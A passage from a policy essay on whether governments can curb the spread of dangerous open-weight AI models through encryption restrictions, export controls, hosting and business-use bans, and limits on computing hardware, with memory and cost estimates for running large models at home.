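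Bostrom doesn't recommend building the system either. He says only that a vulnerable world would give us a reason to want it, and that other reasons could outweigh this one. For example, the system could make a dictatorship very hard to remove, even if its builders didn't intend that.

Civil-liberties advocates give that danger more weight. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues accept that powerful technologies will help criminals as well as dissidents, but they consider concentrated power more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates". They want the law to punish harmful acts instead of controlling everyone's tools in advance. Schnapper-Casteras similarly urges regulators to focus on conduct rather than code.

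Punishing people after the crime works well for fraud or hacking, where the victims survive and the police can look for the culprit. It doesn't fully answer Bostrom's case, because punishment after a pandemic would not bring back the dead, and prison may not deter a person who is ready to die. Defenders of civil liberties can reply that a surveillance state would also be a catastrophe, and could last for generations. They can also ask for evidence that a technology that dangerous exists before people give up their privacy. Even if a few models turn out to be that dangerous, that would not justify treating every encrypted file as a threat.

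Police can also look for things other than the model, since someone who wants to release a virus needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes a raid on a house in Las Vegas in January 2026, where police and the FBI found laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquid. A man linked to the house had run an illegal laboratory in California, which investigators discovered in 2023. They knew then that he might have connections in Las Vegas, but only a separate tip three years later led to the second site. This was an alarming failure of oversight. Closer checks on laboratories and suppliers might have prevented it, but reading encrypted files would not obviously have done so.

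### What would restricting encryption achieve?

A government that banned uploads of encrypted files unless it had the key would first have to recognise those files, and an uploader could pass off an encrypted model as an ordinary quantised one. The uploader might also avoid platforms altogether. Free encryption programs are available worldwide, as the United States learned when it tried to control their export. Someone willing to break a law against sharing a dangerous model would probably also break a law against encrypting it, so the restriction would mostly affect people who obey both laws. Even if everyone obeyed, officials would still have to test unfamiliar models to find out which ones to stop.

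Restricting encryption could also make dangerous models easier to steal. A developer that keeps its most capable model private has to store the weights, back them up and move them between data centres. If the weights are encrypted, a thief who copies a file gets nothing useful without the key. The CryptoTensors format of Zhu and colleagues is based on this principle.

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. Gomes recommends using trusted execution environments for this, which are protected areas of a chip that keep data hidden from other programs on the same machine, and sometimes from the machine's owner. These also depend on encryption, because the weights have to stay hidden on their way to the chip.

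A government that feared the spread of powerful models would want developers to encrypt them well. The US export exemption for encrypted files already relies on strong encryption.

Officials could try to keep this benefit by licensing approved companies to use strong encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI would qualify, but a small start-up or a university might have to wait for approval, and its models would be easier to steal in the meantime. The licences would also create a list of the organisations whose files are most worth stealing. Because the same encryption methods protect banks, hospitals and private messages, the government would have to either license much of the economy or exempt most ordinary uses, in which case people could use the exempt software to hide models.

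### Controls that don't involve reading files

A government can act at other points, some of them before anyone has copied the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control when they publish weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are publication, hosting, business use and computing power.

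Before publication, the only copies of a model are normally on its developer's systems. The government knows who the developer is and can require tests or forbid the release. It doesn't have to search the internet for encrypted copies unless somebody has stolen the weights.

China has proposed a control of this kind. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of restricted technologies that would require a licence to export the weights of large models, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The rule would apply to a model that meets any one of three tests:

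- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the draft excludes anything already public. The ministry evidently accepts that it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

Applying the parameter test doesn't require inspecting files in transit, because the developer knows how many parameters the model has. But a developer could avoid the test by designing a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The draft could also temporarily increase releases of large models, because companies have a reason to publish them before it becomes law. It is also unclear about whether posting weights on a website counts as an export. The registration form for the interim period includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks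 may refer to open releases.

The United States can order an American company not to publish a model, but it has no equivalent power over Moonshot, a Chinese company, and needs the Chinese government's help. Amodei acknowledges that compulsory testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might co-operate on biological weapons, since an engineered virus would threaten its people too. Even at home, the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, according to MacCarthy.

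**Hosting.** A government can order a platform to delete a specific model. The platform will miss encrypted copies whose keys are private, but strangers can't easily find or use those either. A ban would therefore greatly reduce casual downloads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that motivated people can still obtain a copy if somebody has saved it or posted it on another site.

A ban on business use would probably be the easiest to enforce. Companies keep accounts, employ people who may report them and have a lot to lose. A regulator can ask which models they use and, if necessary, inspect the computers that run them, where the weights are in plaintext. The ban would also be expensive, because Chinese models are widely used. In mid-2026 they handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, according to National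 Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

Schnapper-Casteras asks how such a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or one that somebody had modified and hosted in Europe. A regulator could often establish a model's origin by comparing weights, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much change makes a model a different one. The larger weakness, which Amodei identifies, is that a ban on business use is easiest to enforce against the people least likely to launch an attack.

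A government can limit access to computing power by restricting who buys advanced chips or rents time on them. This mainly limits who can train powerful models, but it can also limit who can run them if the models are large enough.

The American rule of November 2026 covers chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The government expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and treats a refusal to supply this information as a warning sign.

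An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 GB of memory, scores about 15,800 on this measure:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of about 20 such chips, less than 3 per cent of the threshold. The rule could hinder a Chinese developer that wanted to train a large model abroad, but it would not catch a small group that rented enough chips to run one. The government would need a much lower threshold and checks on customers from every country to catch such a group, and data centres would then have to investigate many ordinary businesses.

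Smugglers evade chip controls too. Gomes cites a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The US Justice Department had broken it up by December 2025. He would like future chips to record or limit what they do, for example by blocking very large jobs unless the owner has proved they are permitted. He recognises that older chips lack such features and that the system would need civil liberties safeguards. A chip that reported on its owner's work would be a form of surveillance too, although a government could limit the requirement to data-centre hardware and exempt phones and home computers.

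### Why the size of the model matters

A model is useless to someone who can't run it, and the main obstacle is memory. At 4 bits per weight, the weights of Kimi K3 take up:

2,800,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400,000,000,000 bytes (1,400 GB)

The 7.5-billion-parameter model needs only 3.75 GB at the same precision, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 normally needs a cluster of servers or one very powerful server. The published version of Kimi K3 is 1,560 GB, somewhat larger than the calculation suggests. Its number format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1,490 GB, and some parts are presumably stored at higher precision.

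Quantising Kimi K3 further makes it smaller but less accurate. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and training models, offers the versions in the middle of this table. Unsloth's accuracy figures probably show how often each smaller version chooses the same next piece of text as the original.

| Model | Size of the weights | Accuracy | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as published | 1,560 GB | Original | About 20 chips with 80 GB each |
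| Kimi K3, "2-bit" | 861 GB | About 90% | About 11 such chips |
| Kimi K3, "1-bit" | 594 GB | About 79% | A high-end workstation, or a Mac Studio linked to a second device |
| 7.5-billion-parameter model, 4-bit | 3.75 GB | Not measured here | A laptop |

The second device in the Mac Studio set-up has 128 GB of memory, so the Mac has to hold the other 466 GB. Few home computers have nearly that much memory. But a determined person could buy one that does without running a data centre, so Kimi K3's size makes it difficult but not impossible to run at home.

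Someone with more patience could also keep most of the weights on a disk. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page says the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or piece of a word. At 4 bits each, those parameters take up 52 GB. If the computer had to read all of them from a disk at 5 GB a second, each token would take about 10 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer would take nearly three hours. An automated cyberattack that needed 100,000 tokens would take 12 days. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would speed this up, but the setup would still be poorly suited to attacking a target that was watching for intrusions, though it might be good enough for someone who wanted a few answers about a virus.

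Copying even this model is easy by comparison. Its 1,560 GB fit on a 2-terabyte drive, and a 100-megabit connection can download them in about 35 hours.

A ban on a large model can therefore work even if the government can't stop people from copying it. A government can let encrypted copies of Kimi K3 circulate and still make the model hard to use at scale, because most people who want to run it quickly have to buy or rent expensive hardware. Controls on that hardware would miss some of these people and would need much lower thresholds than the November rule, but they wouldn't depend on reading anyone's files.

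For the 7.5-billion-parameter model, that claim is largely true. Once someone has a copy, they can run it offline without involving a chip seller or cloud company. A ban can still keep the model off well-known sites and out of most businesses, and the police may find it on a suspect's laptop. But a ban can't reliably keep the model from someone determined to have it. The government should give up any aim of preventing every copy from circulating, since restricting encryption wouldn't achieve that either.

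The argument that a model is too dangerous to circulate is usually weaker for small models, because they tend to be less capable. Images from a small generator can still seriously harm the people they depict, but even an imperfect ban on such generators is useful. The difficult case would be a model small enough to run on a laptop that could help someone cause a pandemic. It could be reliably stopped only before publication, and every country with a developer able to make one would have to agree to stop it.

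That case may become more realistic as small models improve. Uren cites a July report by Britain's AI Security Institute that put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Most of those open models were far too large for a laptop. But Gomes notes that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Gomes also notes that developers now publish small models for home computers. A limit on large data centres will cover fewer dangerous models if the same abilities keep becoming available on cheaper machines.
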